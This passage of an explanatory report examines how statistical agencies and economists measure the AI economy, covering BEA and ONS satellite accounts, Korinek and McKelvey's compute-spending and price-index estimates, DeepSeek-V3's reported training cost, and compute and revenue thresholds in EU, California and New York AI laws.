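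Counting data as investment would have raised annual GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by an average of only 0.07 percentage points, which is small for an asset worth 3% of GDP. Spending on data grew only a little faster than the rest of the economy, so including it raises the level of GDP much more than the growth rate. A central bank could therefore ignore this correction, but anyone comparing how much countries invest needs it, because countries will probably adopt the new rule at different times.

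These estimates cover data produced across the economy, not AI training data specifically. Accountants, office staff and government employees produce much of the total, and the industries that contribute most are professional services, government and finance. The deductions for research and software may also remove much of what a frontier developer spends on preparing data. The figures show that an agency can value an asset that nobody sells, but they would barely change if frontier developers doubled their spending on data.

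### Official accounts of the AI economy

BEA's plans for measuring AI itself date from a 2025 working paper, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, which Highfill and colleagues later summarized. The proposed method is a satellite account, like those BEA has built for the marine economy (1.8% of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10%).

BEA starts from its supply and use tables, which show what each industry produces and who buys it. It picks out the relevant products, estimates what share of each belongs in the account, and then calculates how much those shares add to GDP and employment.

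For AI, the second step is the hard one. The tables have thousands of product categories, but none for AI alone. AI chips are grouped with other semiconductors, and models with other software, computer services and research. Suppose software publishing contributes $500 billion to GDP. AI's share of that, which no official survey measures, would add $25 billion to the account if it were 5% and $50 billion if it were 10%.

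Highfill and colleagues suggest several outside sources for these shares. Chipmakers' published financial statements could help with hardware, but they cover worldwide revenue, and the account should include only US production. A private data company sells figures on AI hardware and software, but BEA might not be able to afford them. The pay of data scientists and similar workers could be a rough guide for software. For research, a National Science Foundation survey found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research in 2019, but the survey has not consistently included questions about AI since. New survey questions would be the best solution, but they would take years to produce results.

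The 2025 plan focused on chips, software, computer services and research. Highfill and colleagues say one could argue for including data center construction, and the experimental statistics that BEA's director, Arora, promised for 2026 are supposed to include it, along with energy use. US spending on data centers runs at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so this choice of definition could easily change the total more than any improvement in the data on software.

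The statistics had apparently not appeared by early December. When they do, readers will need to check whether the headline figure is AI's contribution to GDP or the industry's total sales. If a power company sells $1 billion of electricity to a data center, and the data center includes that cost in the $5 billion it charges a developer, total sales are $6 billion, but the contribution to GDP is at most $5 billion.

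How BEA treats models that developers make for their own use will also matter. Carollo and colleagues found that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the US software industry's output. Counting only their sales would leave out the models themselves, which in the invented budget cost more to make than the developer earned from customers.

Britain is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) set out its approach in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. A thematic account is a satellite account that follows the ordinary rules of the national accounts. The ONS has chosen the product categories it considers relevant to AI but has not yet resolved several problems, including who owns AI assets and which country they belong to.

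A separate ONS series on digital infrastructure put UK investment at £11.2 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*. The series leaves out data, cooling systems and power equipment. It also misses any data center that a property company owns, because the ONS classifies that company under real estate. If a property company built a campus in Britain and leased it to a frontier developer, the building would count in total UK investment but not in the digital infrastructure series.

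## Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of what AI spending buys

Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI in each of two years, and the price of the model it uses falls by 90% in between. In the second year, the firm can get ten times as much work from the same model or pay the old price for a better one. Either way, it spends $1 million. To measure how much more AI the money buys, an economist needs a deflator for AI models, which statistical agencies still lack.

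Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the output it bought grew about 24-fold a year. The spending estimate is rough but usable. The output estimate depends almost entirely on how one measures the price of AI, and another method reduces it to about sixfold a year.

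### Electricity, chip-hours and rent

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of data centers' electricity use that SemiAnalysis published in 2024, because the amount of computing a given mix of chips does is proportional to the power it uses. They then use Epoch AI's data on chips and large clusters to work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and multiply those hours by a rental price.

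For example, 1,000 H100s need about 1.45 megawatts, including their servers. If they run all year, they provide 8.76 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the year's computing is worth about $17.5 million.

| Year | Spending on AI computing, billions of dollars | Growth | Computing, millions of H100-equivalents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | | 1.09 | |
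| 2024 | 90.5 | 2.45-fold | 3.41 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 2.42-fold | 10.7 | 3.1-fold |

The $219.2 billion total treats a company that owns its chips as if it rented them from itself at the lowest contract price available, so nobody paid that sum. The total therefore measures the use of chips during the year, whereas capex records their purchase.

Computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. The figures imply a cost of about $33,900 per H100-equivalent in 2023 and $20,500 in 2025.

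As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second, worldwide estimate from Epoch AI's chip sales data. They consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for geography, but worldwide spending grew 10.4-fold over the two years by the chip method, while US spending grew 5.9-fold by the power method. For both to be right, the US share of the world's AI computing would have had to fall by more than 40%, which seems unlikely.

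Both methods count far more than frontier AI spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on computing in 2025, roughly a tenth of the US total. Their spending is also growing faster than the total, roughly tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### The price adjustment

The price data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Korinek and McKelvey group models into bands by their scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and track the price of the cheapest model in each band. They add a new band to the index only in the month after its first model appears, so the launch of an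 expensive new model doesn't look like a price rise.

By this index, the price of a token at fixed capability fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But newer models write longer answers. Epoch AI reports that on one set of mock mathematics competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an average of 593 tokens and scored 8%, while its successor four months later used 1,436 and scored 22%. Across many models, answers grew about 2.2 times longer each year. An answer that cost $35 would therefore cost $2.20 a year later instead of $1, a 16-fold fall.

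For running models, the calculation for 2024 is:

*2.45 (growth in spending) × 35 ÷ 2.2 (fall in price) = 39-fold growth in output*

For training, Korinek and McKelvey use research from 2024 which found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. More precisely, it halves every eight months, so the same computing goes 2.83 times as far after a year. They apply this to the growth in physical computing instead of spending, because better chips also make training cheaper:

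*3.12 (growth in computing) × 2.83 (gain in efficiency) = 8.8-fold growth in output*

The efficiency figure is fairly well supported. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, compares three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. A fourfold rate would raise the training result from 8.8 to 12.5.

The overall 24-fold figure is the simple average of 39 and 8.8. A chained index, which BEA uses for GDP and the paper uses later, would give 18.5-fold from the same numbers.

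### Changing one assumption at a time

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of all AI computing goes to training and research and half to running models, though they call the evidence for this split extremely limited. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models, so running models accounted for 40% of the two combined. The investment firm Activant Capital estimates that running models takes about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023. Replacing the assumed half with either figure changes the result only moderately.

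The paper also holds the rental price of each type of chip constant. Old chips usually get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, although shortages can reverse this. If rents had fallen by 20% a year, spending would have grown 1.96-fold in 2024 instead of 2.45-fold.

Profit margins matter because the paper measures spending by the cost of computing but measures prices by what customers pay. Suppose a provider starts selling at a loss, so that the price of an answer falls from $16 to $1 while the cost of producing it falls only from $16 to $2. Each dollar of computing then produces 8 times as many answers as before, but someone looking only at the price would infer 16 times as many.

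The paper assumes that margins are steady, citing *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), which found that AI companies make modest gross profits from running models. This is weak support, since a modest margin can still be rising or falling. *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026) describes current prices as subsidized and temporary. If that is right, the 39-fold figure is too high.

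By contrast, Anthropic's gross margin rose from −94% in 2024, according to the investor Tunguz, to 40% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If margins rose that much at every company, costs fell faster than prices and output grew by more than 39-fold. But the cheapest model in each band probably comes from a smaller company, and few smaller companies publish their margins.

The table shows how growth in 2024 changes under each alternative. The rents and the sale at half cost are invented cases.

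| Assumption changed | Running models | Training | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39-fold | 8.8-fold | 24-fold |
| Running models takes two-thirds of computing | 39 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Running models takes 40% of computing | 39 | 8.8 | 21 |
| Rents fall by 20% a year | 31 | 8.8 | 20 |
| Providers start the year selling at cost and end it selling at half cost | 19 | 8.8 | 14 |
| Prices fall by 38.5% a year | 4.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

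The last row uses a different price index. This change affects the result more than the invented rents and losses combined, which would still leave the figure for running models at about 16-fold.

### Why another index falls so much more slowly

The 38.5% comes from Bontadini and colleagues. They recorded the launch prices of 21 leading models between March 2023 and March 2026 and fitted a trend to 19 of them. The average of the input and output prices fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after an adjustment for capability. With so few models, the adjusted decline could be anywhere from 14% to 56% a year.

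If prices fall 38.5% a year, a dollar buys 1.63 times as much after a year. With spending growing 2.45-fold a year, the output of running models would grow about 4-fold a year (2.45 × 1.63). From 2023 to 2025, it would have grown about 16-fold by this index and 1,500-fold by Korinek and McKelvey's.

The two indexes track the prices of different models. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens in both years, and in the second year a small model that matches the first year's best costs $0.30. Korinek and McKelvey's method would show a 33-fold fall in price, while Bontadini and colleagues' method would show no change apart from an allowance for the new model's higher score.

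Buyers' choices give some idea of which is closer to the value they receive. A firm that pays $10 for the new model, when it could have the old quality for $0.30, must think the improvement is worth at least $9.70. If it was willing to pay $10 for the old quality, the new model is worth at least $19.70 to it, or about twice as much. It could be worth far more, but the purchase doesn't show that it is worth 33 times as much.

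Bontadini and colleagues also leave out DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 at $1.37 per million tokens, because they treat its price as a deliberate strategy for entering the market. R1 scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $9, so leaving it out removes the kind of price drop that makes the other index fall.

They probably also allow too little for gains in capability. They divide each model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By this measure, three years of progress made the best models less than twice as good. The top score was about 137 in September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since then, according to Epoch AI, so a year of progress amounts to an improvement of roughly 10% under this method.

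Dividing by such a score is hard to justify because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, which makes GPT-5 look 15% better. If the scale were shifted so that every score was 100 points lower, the scores would be 50 and 30, and GPT-5 would look 67% better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, finds that capability on this scale rises in a straight line over time, but that doesn't show how much more useful each extra point makes a model.

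The slower index also does not adjust for longer answers. If it did, and answers grew 2.2 times longer each year, it would show the price of an answer at constant capability rising by about 35% a year. That is hard to believe, which again suggests that the quality adjustment is too weak.

Korinek and McKelvey's index has the opposite weakness, because it follows the cheapest offers even when few people accept them. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar scores, yet accounted for only a quarter of use on OpenRouter in December 2025. The index also uses only the price of input tokens, although output tokens typically cost three times as much and the gap is wider for more capable models.

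The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for a token hardly changed during 2025, but they moved to better models. On a 0-to-1 benchmark index, the score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. If the index is taken at face value, the price per unit of score fell by about a third, close to Bontadini and colleagues' result. But Demirer and colleagues warn that equal steps on their index may not be equally valuable either.

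Even at fixed capability, how fast costs fall depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Replacing the 16-fold figure in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate with these rates would put growth in the output of running models at 60-fold or 8-fold.

### Benchmark scores and economic value

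Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. A model that passes a law exam for a sixteenth of last year's price doesn't make a law firm 16 times as productive, because lawyers still have to check its work and talk to clients. People also use powerful models for simple jobs that older models could do just as well.

Another problem is that Korinek and McKelvey apply token prices to all AI computing. They assume that AI services bring in 1.5 times what it costs to run the models, which implies US revenue of $164 billion in 2025, more than twice the $72 billion that Bontadini and colleagues counted worldwide. Part of the gap comes from free chatbots, which Korinek and McKelvey reasonably count because people benefit from them. But much of the rest is probably computing that companies use themselves, for instance to choose advertisements,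 and there is little reason to think that advertising systems improved as fast as the price of chatbot tokens fell.

### A GDP for AI

The paper then proposes "AI GDP", a measure of all the economic value from AI computation. Korinek and McKelvey ask readers to imagine that every data center and AI laboratory is on an uninhabited island. The island imports electricity and labor, and exports AI services to everyone else. It also trains models, which count as investment. Its chips count as investment too, but they are imported, so the investment and the import cancel out.

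| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| **AI GDP** | **250.7** |

Several of these lines are guesses. The 1.5 markup corresponds to a gross margin of a third. With Anthropic's reported margin of 40%, the markup would be 1.67 and AI GDP would be about $18 billion higher. The last deduction is 10% of the cost of running models, a rate loosely based on consumer internet companies.

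After the price adjustment, AI GDP grew about 27-fold a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars. The 2025 figure is about the size of the US economy. It is so large because it values 2025 output at 2023 prices, at which hardly anyone would have bought so much, so the level is best ignored.

The case for AI GDP is mainly about the future. Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasured AI is not yet large enough to change headline GDP much. Semiconductors and the internet also improved faster than official statistics showed, but they depended on people to use them, and people's limited time held back their effect. AI might replace people's work instead. Buyers would then compare its price with wages rather than with the price of last year's model, so prices might stop falling and the growth in capacity could appear in GDP quite suddenly. Statistics take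 years to develop, so a government that waited for this to happen would not have them in time.

That argument supports collecting data on AI now, but AI GDP would not necessarily give a warning. By this measure, the AI economy grew 27-fold in each of two years, yet productivity hardly changed. A central bank could not infer from a third year of 27-fold growth that productivity would change that year.

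National accountants would have other objections. Official accounts assign production and income to people, companies and governments, and an AI system is none of these. The island's owners live on the mainland, so nearly all of its profit would belong to people elsewhere, as with the multinationals in Ireland. Adding AI GDP to ordinary GDP would count most of it twice, because ordinary GDP already includes it in the output of cloud companies and developers. The account that Highfill and colleagues propose would count the workers who produce AI, whereas AI GDP subtracts their pay as the cost of an import.

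The deflator would be the hardest part for an agency to accept. According to the paper, official statisticians regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20% to 30% a year as extreme, and this deflator falls by 94%. Statisticians have been too cautious before, for example with semiconductors. But an AI deflator would rely on privately maintained benchmarks, as Bontadini and colleagues point out about their own index, and agencies would first have to agree on who controls the tests and how often they change. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on the tests.

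Anthropic hired Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, to lead research at its Anthropic Institute on how AI could reshape economic activity. Korinek and McKelvey disclose the post in their paper and say that Korinek did the work on the paper for the university and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a research organization in Washington. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. A frontier developer benefits if governments think AI is economically important, which is a reason to check the paper's assumptions but not to dismiss its results. The paper gives enough detail for others to redo most of the arithmetic.

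### The part that is ready to use

A policymaker could use the estimates of spending and physical computing now, mainly for their growth rates. Spending is estimated to more than double each year and computing to triple, and growth that fast would be evident despite sizable errors. The levels are less reliable. The estimated average of 10.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States during 2025 seems high compared with Epoch AI's worldwide count of 12 million to 16 million running at the end of that year. Replacing the 2024 electricity projections with measured use would improve the estimates.

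A finance ministry could use the spending figure for a first estimate of what a tax on computing would raise. A 1% tax on $219.2 billion would bring in about $2.2 billion. A tax on actual rental payments would raise less, because many companies own the chips they use.

The rate at which prices fall for a fixed capability is also useful, as long as no one multiplies it by spending and treats the result as economic output. A regulator who wants to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands needs to know how quickly it will become affordable. If using it costs $1 million today and prices fall between 3-fold and 25-fold a year, it will cost between $40,000 and about $330,000 in a year. Even at the higher price, many more buyers could afford it.

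## DeepSeek's reported training cost and the legal thresholds for large models

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American models, and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. That was a reasonable figure for one training run, but a month later commentators were treating it as the cost of developing the model and comparing it with the billions that American companies spend on all their work. Lawmakers need to avoid the same mistake, because several laws on large AI models apply only above a certain amount of computing, cost or revenue.

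### One run at $2 an hour

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. It reported training the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which ran for a combined 2.788 million hours. The H800 matches the H100 in computing speed but has slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Thousands of chip-hours | Millions of dollars |
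|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664 | 5.328 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119 | 0.238 |
| Post-training | 5 | 0.010 |
| **Total** | **2,788** | **5.576** |

This amount is a calculated price for chip time, not a sum DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out, and this was not its only training run. DeepSeek wrote that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments change or remove part of a design to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data.

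DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to the model's reported size and number of training tokens and gets about 2.5 million hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. But the token count also comes from DeepSeek, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the main training would have cost about twice as much.

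The price per hour is a matter of judgment. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume between $1.50 and $3.00 for similar chips. At those prices, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

### What investors made of the figure

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, at the time a record one-day loss for a Wall Street stock. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in a Reuters article, *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*, that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million on training, but they did not mention the exclusions. They wrote that investors feared for the dominance of the AI leaders if models could be this cheap.

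The misunderstanding probably explains only part of the fall. DeepSeek's free assistant had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and the company said its new reasoning model, R1, was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's equivalent. The $5.6 million also left out the second phase of training that turned V3 into R1, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 gave no figure for compute.

Amodei rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model released months earlier, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. By that comparison, DeepSeek's run was perhaps five times cheaper, rather than several hundred times. Amodei was not neutral, since he headed a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but comparing one training run with another is the right approach.

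Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

That isn't the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that set it up, and they used them for trading, serving customers and research. In a year, 50,000 chips could provide 438 million chip-hours, of which V3's training used 0.6%.

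### Final runs and the research behind them

Better evidence on research costs came in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated how much of that spending went to the final training runs of released models, and compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

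| Developer | Period | R&D computing, millions of dollars | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

The shares are rough. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run from the model's compute, assuming that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in ordinary training. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out that model's family lowers the share to about 12%. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its R&D figure covers only computing bought from outside suppliers.

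If DeepSeek's final runs also took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D computing, the R&D computing for V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. Three companies are a small sample, but tens of millions of dollars is a more sensible estimate for V3 than $5.6 million or $1.6 billion.

Other published figures are easy to misread in the same way. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for MiniMax-M1, but this covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on an existing model. It is about 0.4% of MiniMax's spending on R&D computing for the year. The table also lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024.

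The low figures can still help a government judge who could copy a model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can skip much of the experimentation, so the cost of the final training run may be closer to the cost of copying a model than the full cost of developing it is.

### Three ways to price GPT-4

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, compare three methods.

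The simplest way to estimate training cost is DeepSeek's, which multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. This method needs little information, but it can misstate the costs of large developers, which usually own their chips or negotiate lower rents.

The second method counts the value that the hardware loses while it trains the model:

*cost = value of a chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32*

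Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000. Chips lose value at an annual rate of 0.32 as better ones arrive, and a year has 8,760 hours, so using the chip for 1,000 hours costs about $1,500, plus electricity.

The third method covers the model's whole development. It adds the computing used for experiments and failed attempts, which Cottier and colleagues assume brings total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. It also adds the pay of researchers and engineers, including company shares. Across four models, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost.

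| What the figure covers | GPT-4, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Hardware value and energy used by the final run | 40 |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | About 80 |
| Whole development, including staff | About 140–190 |
| Buying all the hardware | 800 |

Two of these rows are derived from other figures. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on rental prices are about twice as high on average, which suggests $80 million for GPT-4. They estimated the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of total development costs for the models they studied, which implies a total of $140 million to $190 million. That could well be too low, because Denain and Wu's shares suggest that R&D computing costs four to ten times as much as the final runs. Their figures, however, include basic research that may not belong to any one model.

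All four amounts are defensible. A lender would want to know about the $800 million, because somebody had to raise it before training began. An economist measuring the cost of a year's output would use one of the smaller figures.

Frontier developers have apparently not published the cost of their 2026 models, so current estimates are extrapolations. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware and energy costs for the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The low and high ends of their range for the growth rate would give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion.

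OpenAI's budget implies a similar figure. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If 50% of that goes to R&D and 9.6% of the R&D share goes to final training runs, OpenAI will spend about $2.4 billion on final runs for all its models. The largest single run could plausibly cost $1 billion, but either percentage could be out of date.

### Four legal thresholds

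The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), they must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and keep records of how they estimated the number of operations.

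The Commission accepts two methods, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. DeepSeek-V3 shows how they work. One starts from the model's design. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter (a number that the model learns) in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so the total is:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

The other method multiplies chip-hours by the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reach. With Denain and Wu's assumptions, the result is between 2.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An outsider can't narrow that range to within 30%, but DeepSeek could, because it can measure how fast its own chips ran.

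California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for any later fine-tuning. Only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish details about each new model, including its release date and supported languages, but not its compute.

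New York originally based its threshold on spending on compute. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute for them, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the $100 million test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

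President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes roughly 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Who supplies the figure | Who can check it |
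|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer, to the Commission | Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Developer, for its own use | Attorney General, when enforcing the law |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Developer | Department of Financial Services |
| US executive order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP; clusters of 10²⁰ operations a second | Developer or cluster owner, to the Commerce Department | Commerce Department |

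The two state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025, Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Who checks the developer's figure

All four rules start with the developer's own figure, and the Commission has the strongest powers to check it. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit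 had only 36 staff shortly before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California's position is weaker, because no agency routinely receives the figure. Outsiders disagree about whether the law covers anyone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says that the thresholds already capture three. Brookings is almost certainly wrong about the size of the gap, because California's threshold is only ten times the EU's, and WilmerHale said in July 2025 that a significant number of developers had already passed the EU's.

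An employee would be the most likely person to expose a false figure. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them.

Self-reporting is more reliable when developers gain little by lying. The large developers were publishing safety plans before SB 53 required them, so they have little reason to hide a training run from California. Self-reporting would be much less reliable if a law banned runs above a threshold or taxed them heavily.

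### Just above and just below

With a 30% margin of error, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the Commission might have used as much as 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. If an estimate is between about 7.7 and 14.3 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

The EU can tolerate this because its threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't risky enough to qualify, and the Commission can designate a model below it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

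A company that adapts somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company may not know that figure. If it doesn't, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). That is about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

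SB 53 has no margin for error around its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer has to publish a report on a model that used slightly more than that, but has no duties for one that used 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Crossing the threshold has only modest consequences, though, unless the developer also has more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's dollar threshold would have been more awkward, because coverage could depend on the price assumed for chip time. At V3's efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 85 million chip-hours and cost $170 million at $2 an hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* assumes a price of about $1.16 an hour, at which the same run would cost $98 million. A developer with one such model would be covered at the first price and exempt at the second. A law can prescribe which price to use, but market rents change, so if two developers did identical work a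 year apart, only one might be covered.

Penalties based on cost also depend on how cost is defined. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have set some fines as a percentage of computing cost, according to ZwillGen. For GPT-4, a 10% fine, for example, would be $4 million if cost meant the hardware and energy used in the final training run, and about $8 million if it meant the price of renting computing from a cloud provider.

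### Compute, revenue or total spending

Compute's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on prices, exchange rates or who owns the chips. A developer also knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can prepare. A revenue threshold may not apply until after training. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, SB 53 would not treat it as large until January 2027, even if it had trained a frontier model in spring 2026.

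Compute is also more closely related than training cost to what a model can do, but the relationship keeps changing. V3's training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet DeepSeek reported performance comparable to leading closed models of 2024. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. Lowering it every year would bring in small developers and universities, most of which lawmakers aren't worried about.

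Training one model on another's output also makes thresholds harder to apply, because the final run can be small even when the work behind it was enormous. New York's original law addressed this through its $5 million threshold. SB 53 has no explicit rule for such models. Under the EU's guidelines, the original model's compute also counts toward whether a smaller version is a general-purpose model.

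Revenue is much easier to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and often to auditors. A revenue threshold also spares small companies the expense of compliance. But revenue is a poor measure of a developer's technical ability. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could train V3 without large sales of its own. Counting affiliates' revenue would bring DeepSeek over the threshold only if the same people control both companies and High-Flyer's revenue is high enough.

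A threshold based on a company's total R&D computing would cover the experiments and unreleased models that a single-run threshold misses. It would also stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its work into several smaller runs. Deciding what to include is difficult, though. Nearly all of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training in 2025 would presumably count, but at Google or Meta, someone would have to separate frontier research from work on advertising and recommendations, and outside analysts have only been able to guess at that split.

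It seems reasonable for California to use compute to decide which models its law covers and revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The cost of training one model is the worst available test because it is itself calculated from compute, and the choice of price adds another source of error.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, which favors a compute threshold, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered, which favors a revenue threshold.

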